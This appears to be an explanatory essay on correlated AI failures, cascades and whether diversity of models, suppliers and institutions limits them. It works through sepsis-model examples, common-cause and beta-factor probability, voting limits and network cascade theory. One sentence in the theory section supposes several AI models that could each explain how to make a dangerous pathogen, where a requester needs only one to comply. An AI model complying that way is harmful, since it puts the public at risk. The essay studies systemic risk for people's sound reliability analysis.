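# Correlated and Uncorrelated AI Failure, and Whether Diversity Limits Cascades

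## Isolated failures, shared causes and cascades

AI failures are correlated when several systems tend to fail on the same occasions, and uncorrelated when one system's failure does not change the odds that the others fail. Correlation can arise because systems share something, such as a supplier or training data, or because one system's mistake becomes the next system's input. A society can usually work around failures that arrive one at a time, but it may have no means left to do so when they arrive together. Engineers met this problem in nuclear plants and power grids, and economists met it in banking, long before computer scientists studied it in AI. Computer scientists mostly discuss it as *monoculture*, a population in which most members use the same design, model or supplier.

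Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to estimate, from each patient's record, the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model wrongly gives low scores to septic patients who have no fever. If only that hospital uses the model, the flaw doesn't make other hospitals more likely to miss a case. If every hospital in the country uses it, they all miss the same kind of patient, perhaps in the same week if an infection that causes little fever is spreading, even though no hospital has passed anything to another. An error can also spread between hospitals when only one has the flawed model. Suppose its output enters the patient's record as "sepsis unlikely". When the patient moves to a second hospital, the software there reads the record and lowers its own estimate, and the software at a third hospital then reads both entries.

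The lone hospital has an *isolated failure*, which is confined to a single system or domain and does not make other failures more likely. When every hospital runs the model, the result is a *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail together because of something they share, without one having to cause another's failure. The travelling record produces a *cascade*, a failure that spreads because each failed system makes others fail.

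Engineering standards make the same distinction. The International Electrotechnical Commission's Electropedia entry *common cause failures* (2015) defines them as failures with a single cause among items that would otherwise count as independent, and notes that they make redundancy less effective. An oil and gas industry definition, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure*, adds that the failures "are not consequences of each other", which excludes cascades. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* describes cascades in power grids, in which each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. The two problems need different remedies. Cutting the data link between hospitals stops the false entry from spreading but doesn't help hospitals that all run the flawed model. Replacing the model in half of the hospitals halves the number exposed to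 its flaw, but the replacement may accept a false entry as readily as the old model did.

### Models, weights, copies and agents

A *language model* is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a sequence. It can produce summaries, program code or clinical notes by making that prediction repeatedly. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

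*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an *AI agent* as an AI system that observes and acts in an environment, often to achieve a specified goal. An agent built on a language model combines the model with other software, such as tools, a memory and a way to exchange messages with other agents.

A *copy* of a model is another running instance of the same weights. Copies may receive different instructions and data, and because language models pick their words partly at random, two copies can answer the same question differently. But they share every flaw in their weights, so a thousand copies offer no more protection against such a flaw than one does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, repeats a stronger claim from the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan that when institutions use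 the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. This is true when the copies receive the same input and respond to it in the same way. The correlation is weaker when the inputs differ, as they do between hospitals with different patients.

### The hospital example in practice

Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a regression, roughly a weighted sum of facts about the patient, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes its weights as static. Several outside evaluations found that it performed poorly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with its successor on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.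 The main measure was the chance that a model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On this measure, the original model ranged from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another. So a common cause need not produce equal failures, and a hospital that checks a shared model only on its own patients learns little about how well it performs elsewhere.

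The successor, which Epic released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and Epic's customers can tune it on their own past patients. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at all four sites. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The tuned versions share a design and a developer, but they behave differently. One site had to set its alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another had to set it at 37. Most real deployments probably fall between separate systems and exact copies, as these do.

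There is less evidence for the cascade. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested one step of it on the records of 300 hospital admissions. They had one language model rewrite a passage of a patient's notes and add a diagnosis absent from the record, worded as an open possibility. A second model then summarised the stay, once from the altered notes and once from the same notes without the added diagnosis. The diagnosis reappeared in about 25% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in about 16% when it was not. With five other summarising models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31%. When the diagnosis reappeared, it was almost always still worded as a possibility. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

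A clinician on the team checked 24 cases and judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to prompt needless tests or a change of treatment. The numbers are small, the AI text was synthetic, and nothing travelled between hospitals. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, describe how an error would spread further if a later note copied it, a referral summarised it or another AI tool took it in. They use this to argue for following notes after signing, and do not present it as a measured rate.

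A cascade can start with a human mistake, and it doesn't require a common model. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of simulated consultations, one vendor's note-taking system carried 11 of 20 mistakes by human interpreters into the clinical notes, and another vendor's carried 12.

A common cause can also help a cascade spread, and a cascade can create a new common cause. If the receiving hospital runs the same flawed sepsis model as the sending one, its software has the same blind spot and will not contradict the entry "sepsis unlikely". *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes how notes written by AI enter the datasets on which developers train later medical models. If those notes leave out signs of disease, the models learn to treat their absence as normal, and every model trained on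 the notes can then make the same error without it being copied from record to record. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of US hospitals in a 2025 survey already used AI to draft notes from recordings of consultations.

### Shared dependencies and shared weaknesses

How to investigate a common-cause failure depends on what the systems share. A *shared dependency* is a component, supplier or decision-maker that apparently separate systems all rely on, such as a cloud data centre, a chip maker or the company that hosts the model. If it stops, everything that relies on it stops. A *shared weakness* is a flaw that separate systems have in common, so that the same input or event makes each of them fail. For example, two sepsis models from rival firms could both miss sepsis in patients without fever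 because both firms trained on records in which doctors seldom diagnosed it in such patients. This could happen even if the firms had never dealt with each other or bought from the same supplier.

Investigators can find dependencies by mapping suppliers. Richwine and colleagues did a simple version of this with a questionnaire and found that 53% of the hospitals used Epic's record system and that, among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the supplier of their records. A map can also include the sources of a supplier's training data. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic trains its predictive models on data from a small number of hospitals before offering them to its customers. Mapping is laborious because a contract usually names only the direct supplier, though the other dependencies are recorded in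 somebody's files. NIST, the US standards institute, advises organisations in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021) to analyse components from different suppliers for common elements such as software libraries.

No such file lists the weaknesses that systems share. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes common-cause failure in a plant's control systems as a single specific event triggering a systematic fault, so the fault can sit unnoticed in every system until that event occurs. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model, pass a new kind of fraud because the base model misreads its wording, and their agreement looks like confidence. A supplier map would have shown the common base model, but not what different base models can share, which according to Reid and colleagues includes their basic design, overlapping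 text from the web and similar training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models were more correlated with each other than with the truth. The correlation was stronger among models from the same company, but mixing companies did not remove it.

The remaining method is to test the systems on the same inputs, including rare and hostile ones, and record where they fail together. Testers can find only the weaknesses their inputs trigger, and they also have to decide how much agreement is too much. Two good models will agree on most easy questions because both are right. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that this judgment depends on the baseline chosen for independence and on which models and questions are included in the test. Testing is still worthwhile, but a correlation figure is hard to interpret without its baseline.

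### What counts as diversity

*Architectural diversity* means differences in how systems are built, trained and supplied. NIST treats architecture, design and supply chain separately, and an organisation can vary one while leaving the others uniform. Such variety need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make conflicting predictions about the same people.

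*Institutional distribution* is the spread of ownership, control and oversight across several independent organisations or states. It concerns who can change a system, inspect it or switch it off. Ten hospitals running ten different models that one company updates would have architectural diversity but little institutional distribution. The reverse would be true if they ran ten copies of one model and each hospital alone controlled its copy.

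The third term, *response diversity*, comes from ecology and refers to differences in how systems that do the same job react to the same disturbance. *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* defines it as differences in how species that perform the same function respond to the environment. Having many such species is not enough. According to *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change*, if they all respond alike, a disturbance affects the whole group in the same way and resilience is low. Walker, Crépin and Nyström, in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*, extend the idea to public health, transport and food production, and argue that people must now design and manage it deliberately. In the hospital example, a blood test that does not depend on temperature adds response diversity,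 but a second model that also relies on fever does not.

Counting vendors is an obvious shortcut, but it measures none of these. Epic supplies two sepsis models built by different methods, which a vendor count records as one. The opposite error, overstating diversity, may be more common, and NIST warns that diversity "can be more apparent than real". About half of the hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported tools they had developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think that most of these were modified commercial models, so hundreds of apparent developers could be relying on a handful of base models. A vendor count also doesn't show who owns the vendors, whether one host could halt them all, or how the systems behave under stress.

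### Failure on the scale of a civilisation

From here on, a failure is *civilisation-scale* if a whole society loses functions it depends on faster than it can replace them. These functions include electricity, clean water, food distribution, payments and medical care. The number of AI systems that fail does not determine whether a failure is civilisation-scale. If every sepsis model in a country failed tonight, doctors could go back to laboratory tests and their own judgement by morning, provided they had kept the skill. A payment system outage that lasts an afternoon is a nuisance, but it could become a catastrophe if it continued for months with no substitute.

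Correlation matters to both halves of the definition. Lewis and Petit, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, stress that infrastructures depend on one another, so a breakdown in one can spread and make a crisis larger. Repair also depends on these connections, because crews restoring a power grid need fuel and communications. If all three fail at once, each failure delays the recovery of the others.

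In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) use broader criteria for systemic risk: the scale of the harm, the collapse of social functions beyond the sum of individual injuries, possible irreversibility, and the complexity that lets effects spread. They also criticise the EU's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, identified mainly by training computation, because a smaller system deep inside critical infrastructure may matter more. The definition based on lost functions also implies that a smaller system could pose more systemic risk than a larger one.

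### The question and the evidence

It is not obvious that diversity in architecture, institutions or responses lowers the chance that AI failures reach this scale, and in some cases it may do nothing or make matters worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that, on informational grounds, several algorithms are better than one, provided the single algorithm is only as good as each of its rivals. If the shared model is much better than the alternatives, using a variety of models may lead to fewer joint failures but more failures overall.

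The evidence comes from very different sources. Probability theory and network models give exact results, but only for the correlations and connections assumed. Experiments can measure whether today's models make the same errors and whether agents pass errors on, though only on limited tasks and over short periods. Incident reports cover real services, almost all of which people managed to restore. Crops and fish stocks provide longer records of diversity's effects, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* cautions against settling the question for algorithms by a quick analogy with agriculture. In markets, separate risks have come to coincide, though the institutions involved differ from AI systems in many ways. Expert judgement and written scenarios, such as one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, do address civilisation-scale failure, but they are forecasts rather than observations.

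No AI failure on that scale has happened, and nobody could responsibly stage one. Any estimate of how much diversity would help therefore relies on findings from smaller systems or other kinds of system, and no one has checked whether those findings hold at that scale.

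## Theory: the probability of failing together

Probability theory shows how much diversity helps once someone has specified how often each system fails and how the failures are related. The calculations below leave out failures that spread from one system to another, which require a model of the connections between systems.

### Five systems that each fail 1% of the time

Suppose five AI models screen every patient in a hospital for sepsis, and each misses 1% of the patients who have it. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given patient with sepsis is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. The probability that at least one misses the patient is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. If the five models are copies that respond identically, both probabilities are 1%, because either all of them miss the patient or none does.

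Most real groups fall between these extremes. Engineers describe them with the *common-cause fraction*, or beta factor, the share of a system's failures that come from causes that affect the whole group. If the fraction is 10%, each model misses 0.1% of patients for a shared reason and about 0.9% for independent reasons. All five miss the same patient about 0.1% of the time, because five independent misses almost never coincide.

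| How the failures are related | At least one model fails | At least three fail | All five fail | Average number of failures per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% | 0.05 |
| Common-cause fraction of 10% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Identical | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |

The average number of failures per patient is five times 1%, or 0.05, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation only affects whether many patients have one failure each or a few patients have several at once. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, diversity makes no difference to the average harm.

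Diversity does matter when the harm depends on how many systems fail at once. It helps when harm requires many systems to fail, and it hurts when a single failure is enough. Suppose an alarm from any one of five models brings a doctor. A septic patient then goes unnoticed only if all five miss the case, which is a hundred million times less likely with independent models than with copies. But suppose each model also raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients, and any alarm leads to antibiotics. Five copies would cause needless treatment for 1% of healthy patients, and five independent models for 4.9%.

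The hospital could avoid this trade-off by acting only when at least three models raise an alarm. With independent errors, that rule would cut both missed cases and needless treatments to about one in 100,000. Some dangers don't allow a vote, however. If five AI models could each explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, someone who wants the instructions needs only one of them to comply. By contrast, if any one of five networks can carry a country's payments, the country loses the service only when all five are down. A civilisation-scale failure could take either form, so the value of diversity depends on the function at stake and how many systems must fail before society loses it.

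### Causes that strike the whole group

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the formula for the beta-factor model in a handbook for risk analysts: Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ. Q is the total failure probability of one component, and β is the fraction of that probability due to common causes. The model assumes a common cause disables every component in the group, so it ignores causes that would disable only two out of five.

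This puts a lower limit on the joint failure rate. With a fraction of 10%, two sepsis models both miss 0.108% of patients, three all miss 0.1001%, and five all miss 0.1000%. Models after the second add almost no protection against a joint miss, but each adds cost and false alarms.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996) cites a British study of hardware in which the fraction ranged from 0.07 to 0.4 in the available data. The study considered a three-component system that works as long as two components work, and that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each would need to fail less than 1.8% of the time. Allowing for common causes, each must fail less than 0.5% of the time. There is no reason to expect the same fraction for AI models.

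Littlewood also doubts that the common-cause fraction stays constant as components improve. Suppose the developers of the five sepsis models halve the misses peculiar to each model, from 0.9% to 0.45%, but don't reduce the misses from shared causes. Each model then misses 0.55% of patients, and the fraction rises from 10% to 18%. All five still miss the same 0.1% of patients. An analyst who still used 10% would wrongly expect the joint rate to fall to 0.055%.

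For its own plant models, the NRC uses the more detailed alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities to failures of exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. This method requires more data, and analysts still have to decide which components to group together. The handbook generally puts diesel generators in separate groups if they differ enough to have different failure rates. It acknowledges that this can understate the risk, since the generators may still share maintenance practices and surroundings, and notes that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. Their different drives gave no protection against a fault in a part that both kinds contained.

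### What averaging cannot remove

Many systems produce a number, such as a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, and users average several forecasts in the hope that the errors cancel. The more correlated the errors are, the less they cancel. Let s² be the variance of each forecast's error, which measures how widely the error scatters around its mean. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two forecasts, where 0 means they are uncorrelated and 1 means they move together exactly.

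The variance of a sum of N errors has two sources. Each error contributes its own variance, which gives N·s². Each error also varies together with the N − 1 others, which gives N(N − 1)·r·s². Averaging divides the sum by N, and so divides its variance by N²:

Variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

As N grows, (1 − r)·s²/N shrinks towards zero. The other term, r·s², does not depend on N, so adding systems never removes it. If r is 0.5, the average of five forecasts has 60% of the variance of a single forecast, and the average of a million still has 50%. Lowering the correlation reduces the variance much more. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of only five forecasts has 28% of the variance of a single forecast.

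Negatively correlated errors would cancel faster than independent ones, but the errors in a large group cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. Since a variance cannot be negative, the average pairwise correlation cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five systems and −0.01 for 101. The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If every forecast is 5% too low, the average is too, even if the forecasts are otherwise uncorrelated.

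*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to AI agents that trade in a financial market. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of similar agents would still leave a variance of at least 0.010, about half that of one agent.

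A similar floor applies to majority votes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives this floor for models whose success depends on a hidden score, with one part shared by all the models and another specific to each. If each model fails 1% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote among an unlimited number of models still fails about 0.05% of the time. That is one-twentieth of a single model's failure rate, but the rate would be zero if the models were independent.

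### Inputs that are hard for every system

Failures can be correlated even when developers have no contact and share no supplier. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. Its advocates hoped that separate work would make failures independent.

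Eckhardt and Lee imagined all the programs that teams might write for a task. The *difficulty* of an input is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Suppose that a customer picks two of the programs at random. For any particular input, knowing that one program fails reveals nothing about the other, so the probability that both fail is the difficulty squared. Nobody knows which input will come next, however, so the overall probability is the average of the squared difficulty across all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

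P(both fail) = p² + Var(difficulty)

where p is the average failure rate of one program. Assuming independence gives only p². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So two programs of this kind fail independently only when no input is harder than any other, which the two researchers thought unlikely in most applications.

In the sepsis example, suppose 90% of septic patients have a fever and 10% do not. Each model misses 0.1% of the patients with a fever and 9.1% of those without, so it still misses 1% of patients overall. The probability that two models both miss a patient is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or 0.000829. This is 8.3 times the independent estimate of 0.0001. A miss is evidence that the patient has no fever, since 91% of misses occur in that group. Once one model has missed a patient, the chance that the other also misses rises from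 1% to 8.3%.

The estimate that assumes independence becomes less accurate as the group grows. All five models miss about one patient in 1.6 million, roughly 6,200 times the independent figure of one in ten billion. Eckhardt and Lee's result therefore rules out a large part of the benefit expected from independence, but in this example the five models still do far better than five copies of one model, which would all miss one patient in 100.

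The same reasoning applies to equipment and its surroundings. Littlewood describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. These conditions can include how well the operator maintains the pumps. Similarly, a war or a pandemic could make many tasks harder for AI systems at the same time.

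Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a voting system would need to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. For a hypothetical population of programs that each failed on 0.02% of inputs, the answer was 17, compared with five if the programs failed independently. They had to assume how difficulty varied across inputs, because little data existed.

Majority voting has a further problem when more than half of the possible programs fail on the same input. Suppose that 60% of programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and that every program succeeds on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.6% of inputs on average. A vote of three fails on 0.65%, a vote of five on 0.68%, and a very large vote on nearly the full 1%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the hard inputs. Adding programs makes the vote worse even though each program is right 99.4% of the time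 on average. Adding programs would still help if the system needed only one of them to be correct.

Experiments with human programmers support the model's main prediction. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson that tested 27 separately written programs on a million cases. The programs failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, voting systems of three programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of the voting systems were less reliable than some of the single programs, so a good average does not guarantee that a particular combination will be reliable.

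The model also applies when one AI system checks another. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers an AI model that writes software and another that checks it for flaws. A flaw escapes if the writer makes it and the checker misses it. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed escape rate by the rate expected if the two models failed independently. A ratio of 1 means independent failure and a higher ratio means correlated failure; for the two sepsis models the equivalent figure is 8.3. The ratio describes a particular pair, so a checker could be nearly independent of one writer and strongly correlated with another. Ghanem expects high ratios when both models come from the same source, because the checker would tend to accept the flaws that the writer tends to make. This is a hypothesis, and the paper describes how to test it.

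### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that every team draws on the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The formula becomes

P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(difficulty for A, difficulty for B)

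where p_A and p_B are the failure rates of the two methods. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both. It is negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than independence.

Suppose method A reads vital signs and misses 9.1% of patients without fever, as before. Method B uses a blood test and misses 9.1% of a different tenth of patients, whose blood changes late. Each method misses 0.1% of everyone else, so each misses 1% overall. Together they miss 0.0019% of patients, which is about a fifth of the independent estimate and about 1/44 of the rate for two models that both use method A. If half of the patients who are hard for A were also hard for B, the pair would miss 0.042%, or about four times the independent estimate. The covariance is zero when a tenth of A's hard patients are also hard for B, which is the overlap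 expected by chance.

It is difficult to know in advance that an overlap is this small. Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Their review mentions one experiment with a negative covariance, but they call that case contrived. Littlewood's numerical example, which uses 20 invented demands on a system with two types of component, may be closer to what a designer can hope for. In that example, a mixed pair failed 6.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% and 7.6% for the two uniform pairs. The rate would have been 2.9% if failures were independent.

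If a system needs only one working component, and its designer knows that the available methods differ but has no reason to prefer one, the best design on average uses every method and divides the components among them as evenly as possible. With five components and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for systems that need two working components out of three.

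The rule holds only when it isn't known which method suits the next input. If the hospital already knows that a patient has no fever, two blood-test models are safer than a mixed pair. The rule also requires methods of similar quality. If a model misses 20% of patients whatever their symptoms, its failures are uncorrelated with method A's. But pairing it with an A model would leave 0.2% of patients undetected, compared with 0.083% for two A models. An uncorrelated partner is better than a second A model only if it misses less than 8.3% of patients.

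### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Testing every pair of systems is not enough to calculate how often a group of three or more will all fail together. Chen gives a short proof of this, applying an old mathematical result to language models. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture enough for this calculation.

Take three systems, A, B and C, and four equally likely situations. The table shows two ways in which their failures could be arranged.

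| Situation (25% each) | Failures come in twos | Failures come alone or all together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both arrangements, each system fails in two situations out of four, or 50% of the time. Any two systems fail together in one situation out of four, or 25% of the time. Since 25% is 50% × 50%, every pairwise correlation is zero, and tests on pairs would suggest independence. But all three systems fail together 25% of the time when failures come alone or all together, and never when they come in twos. If the systems were independent, all three would fail together 12.5% of the time. No formula that uses only the individual and pairwise failure rates can give the right probability of a triple failure in all three cases.

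Which arrangement is worse depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm. If all three systems must fail, the arrangement where failures come in twos never causes harm. If the systems take a majority vote, the majority is wrong 75% of the time in that arrangement and 25% of the time in the other.

The same problem arises at lower failure rates. The five sepsis models that are less accurate for patients without fever have a pairwise correlation of about 0.07, and all five fail together on one patient in 1.6 million. Suppose five other models also miss 1% of patients each. A shared fault makes all of them miss the same 0.074% of patients, perhaps because they read the same corrupted record, and their other misses are independent. Any two of these models miss the same patient as often as any two of the first five, so the pairwise correlation is the same. But all five fail together on about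 one patient in 1,350, which is nearly 1,200 times as often.

The gap widens as the group grows. Adding more models that struggle with the same patients keeps reducing the joint failure rate, but with the shared fault the rate never falls below 0.074%, however many models there are. In tests of 67 language models, Chen found that estimates from pairs of models were too low, and recommends estimating the joint failure rate directly from cases that every model has attempted.

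Measuring joint failures directly is also difficult, because they are rare when a group is working well. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. By the same arithmetic, confirming the rate of one in ten billion for five independent models would take about 46 billion patients. No hospital could run that test, so anyone who quotes such a rate is assuming that the models fail independently.

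## Theory: how failure spreads through a network

A cascade grows if each failure causes more than one further failure on average, and dies out if each causes fewer than one. Mathematicians model this as a *branching process*. Epidemiologists use the same model for the spread of disease and call the average the *reproduction number*.

### A cascade among several types of system

Suppose each AI system in a large population sends its output to four others. When one fails, those four receive false information, such as the entry "sepsis unlikely". Each receiver then fails with probability 0.5 if it is the same type of system as the sender, and 0.05 if it is a different type. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning works for any others.

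If all the systems are of one type, each failure causes an average of 4 × 0.5 = 2 more, so one failure leads to two others, then four, then eight. The cascade has a 9% chance of stopping early because enough receivers happen not to fail. Otherwise it grows until it runs short of working systems.

Now suppose there are four equally common types, mixed at random. Each receiver has a one-in-four chance of being the same type as the sender, so

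Further failures per failure = 4 × (¼ × 0.5 + ¾ × 0.05) = 0.65

Each failure causes an average of 0.65 further failures. This is below 1, so the cascade dies out. Its average size is 1 + 0.65 + 0.65² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.65), or about 2.9 failures including the first.

The protection depends on the probability, q, that a failure passes from one type to another. Each failure causes 0.5 + 3q others, which reaches 1 when q is one in six. Above that threshold, having four types no longer stops the cascade.

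| Chance of passing a failure to a different type | Further failures per failure | Average size of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 1.10 | Can grow without limit |

The average cascade size rises steeply near the threshold. At a q of 0.10, cascades would stay small, and operators might not notice if a shared weakness were pushing q towards one in six. Adding more types raises the threshold, but never above one in four. When q is higher than that, a failure causes more than one other even if every receiver is of a different type.

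Equal shares and random mixing also matter. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) gives the general rule for types of unequal size. A matrix lists how many failures of each type are caused by one failure of each type, and its largest eigenvalue is the growth factor. If one type makes up 70% of the population and the other three 10% each, the factor is about 1.4, so the cascade can grow even with four types. To prevent this at these transmission rates, the largest type has to stay below about 49%. Clustering can also let a cascade grow. If three of each system's four receivers are of its own type, as they might be in a hospital chain with one main supplier, each failure causes 1.55 others on average.

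Biologists have found a comparable limit in disease. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* describes a re-analysis of two earlier data sets, in which genetic diversity among hosts reduced the average success of parasites with a narrow host range, but not of those with a wide one. A parasite with a wide host range is like a failure with a high q.

*Genetic resistance and specificity in sister taxa of Daphnia*, a study of water fleas, cites the biologists Van Baalen and Beekman, who argue that a diverse population is also open to more kinds of parasite, which may offset the slower spread of each. In the branching example, suppose each type has one flaw a year that makes a single system fail and starts a cascade. Four types would have four small cascades a year, with about 11 failures in all, while a uniform population would have one cascade, with a 91% chance of growing out of control. Diversity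 is much safer in that case, but its advantage shrinks once q passes one in six, because each of the four flaws then has some chance of starting a large cascade. If q is above about one in four, at least one large cascade in a year is more likely with four types than with one, although it would reach fewer systems. Outcomes are also less predictable in a uniform population. According to *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, when neither hosts nor parasites are diverse, outcomes vary widely because a host population is either mostly susceptible or mostly resistant.

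### Random failures and attacks on hubs

The branching example gives every system four receivers, but many real networks have a few hubs with many links. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They placed the links in the first at random, so most nodes had about four. They built the second by adding one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced hubs. They then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. Errors do not pass from node to node in this model. Removing a node affects the others only by lengthening or cutting the routes between them.

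When they removed 5% of nodes at random, the average distance between nodes in the network with hubs did not change, because most nodes have few links and a random choice usually picks one of those. When they removed the best-connected 5% instead, the distance doubled. The network broke into fragments after they had removed about 18% of nodes, starting with the best-connected. In the network without hubs, the choice of nodes made little difference, and the network broke up after they had removed about 28%.

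The researchers repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing a random 2.5% of the nodes did not change the average distance between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* reports much the same pattern in food webs, which hold together until about 95% of species have been removed at random but break up when the best-connected 20% or so are removed.

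A cloud host or a widely used base model is a hub of this kind, and having many other suppliers does not make up for its loss. Random removal probably understates the risk to such a hub, since attackers have good reason to target it. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which overturning a settled convention among AI agents required 3% of the agents if they were placed at hubs and 16% if they were placed at random. But getting rid of hubs can make a network more vulnerable to random failures. Albert and colleagues' evenly linked network fell apart at a level of random loss that the network with hubs survived.

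### Systems that follow their neighbours

In the branching example, a single failed sender can make a receiver fail, and each sender acts independently. Some systems instead respond to the proportion of their neighbours that have failed. For example, an AI agent that compares ten sources might change its answer only when at least three disagree with it.

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave each node a threshold, the fraction of its neighbours that must switch before it switches too. Nodes never switch back. Watts linked the nodes at random, switched one on and watched how far the change spread. At the start, hardly any node has more than one switched neighbour, so the change can spread only through *vulnerable* nodes, which a single neighbour is enough to tip. With a threshold of 0.18, a node with five neighbours is vulnerable because one neighbour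 is 20% of them, but a node with six is not, because one is only 17%.

A large cascade is possible if each switched node tips more than one vulnerable node on average. That average is

Σ k(k − 1) · p(k) · F(1/k) / z

where p(k) is the share of nodes with k links, F(1/k) is the share of thresholds no higher than 1/k, and z is the average number of links. A node with k links is k times as likely to be at the end of a given link as a node with one, and it has k − 1 other links through which to pass the change on.

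With a threshold of 0.18, the average is 0.98 in a random network with one link per node, 1.94 with three links, 0.91 with six and 0.10 with ten. Large cascades can therefore start in networks with between about 1 and 5.8 links per node. Below that range, there are too few routes for failure to spread widely, and above it, most nodes have too many neighbours for a single failed one to tip them.

A long record of small failures is weak evidence that a network near the upper limit is safe. In 1,000 trials near that limit, Watts found only one large cascade, but it spread through essentially the whole network. The shock that caused it looked no different from the other 999.

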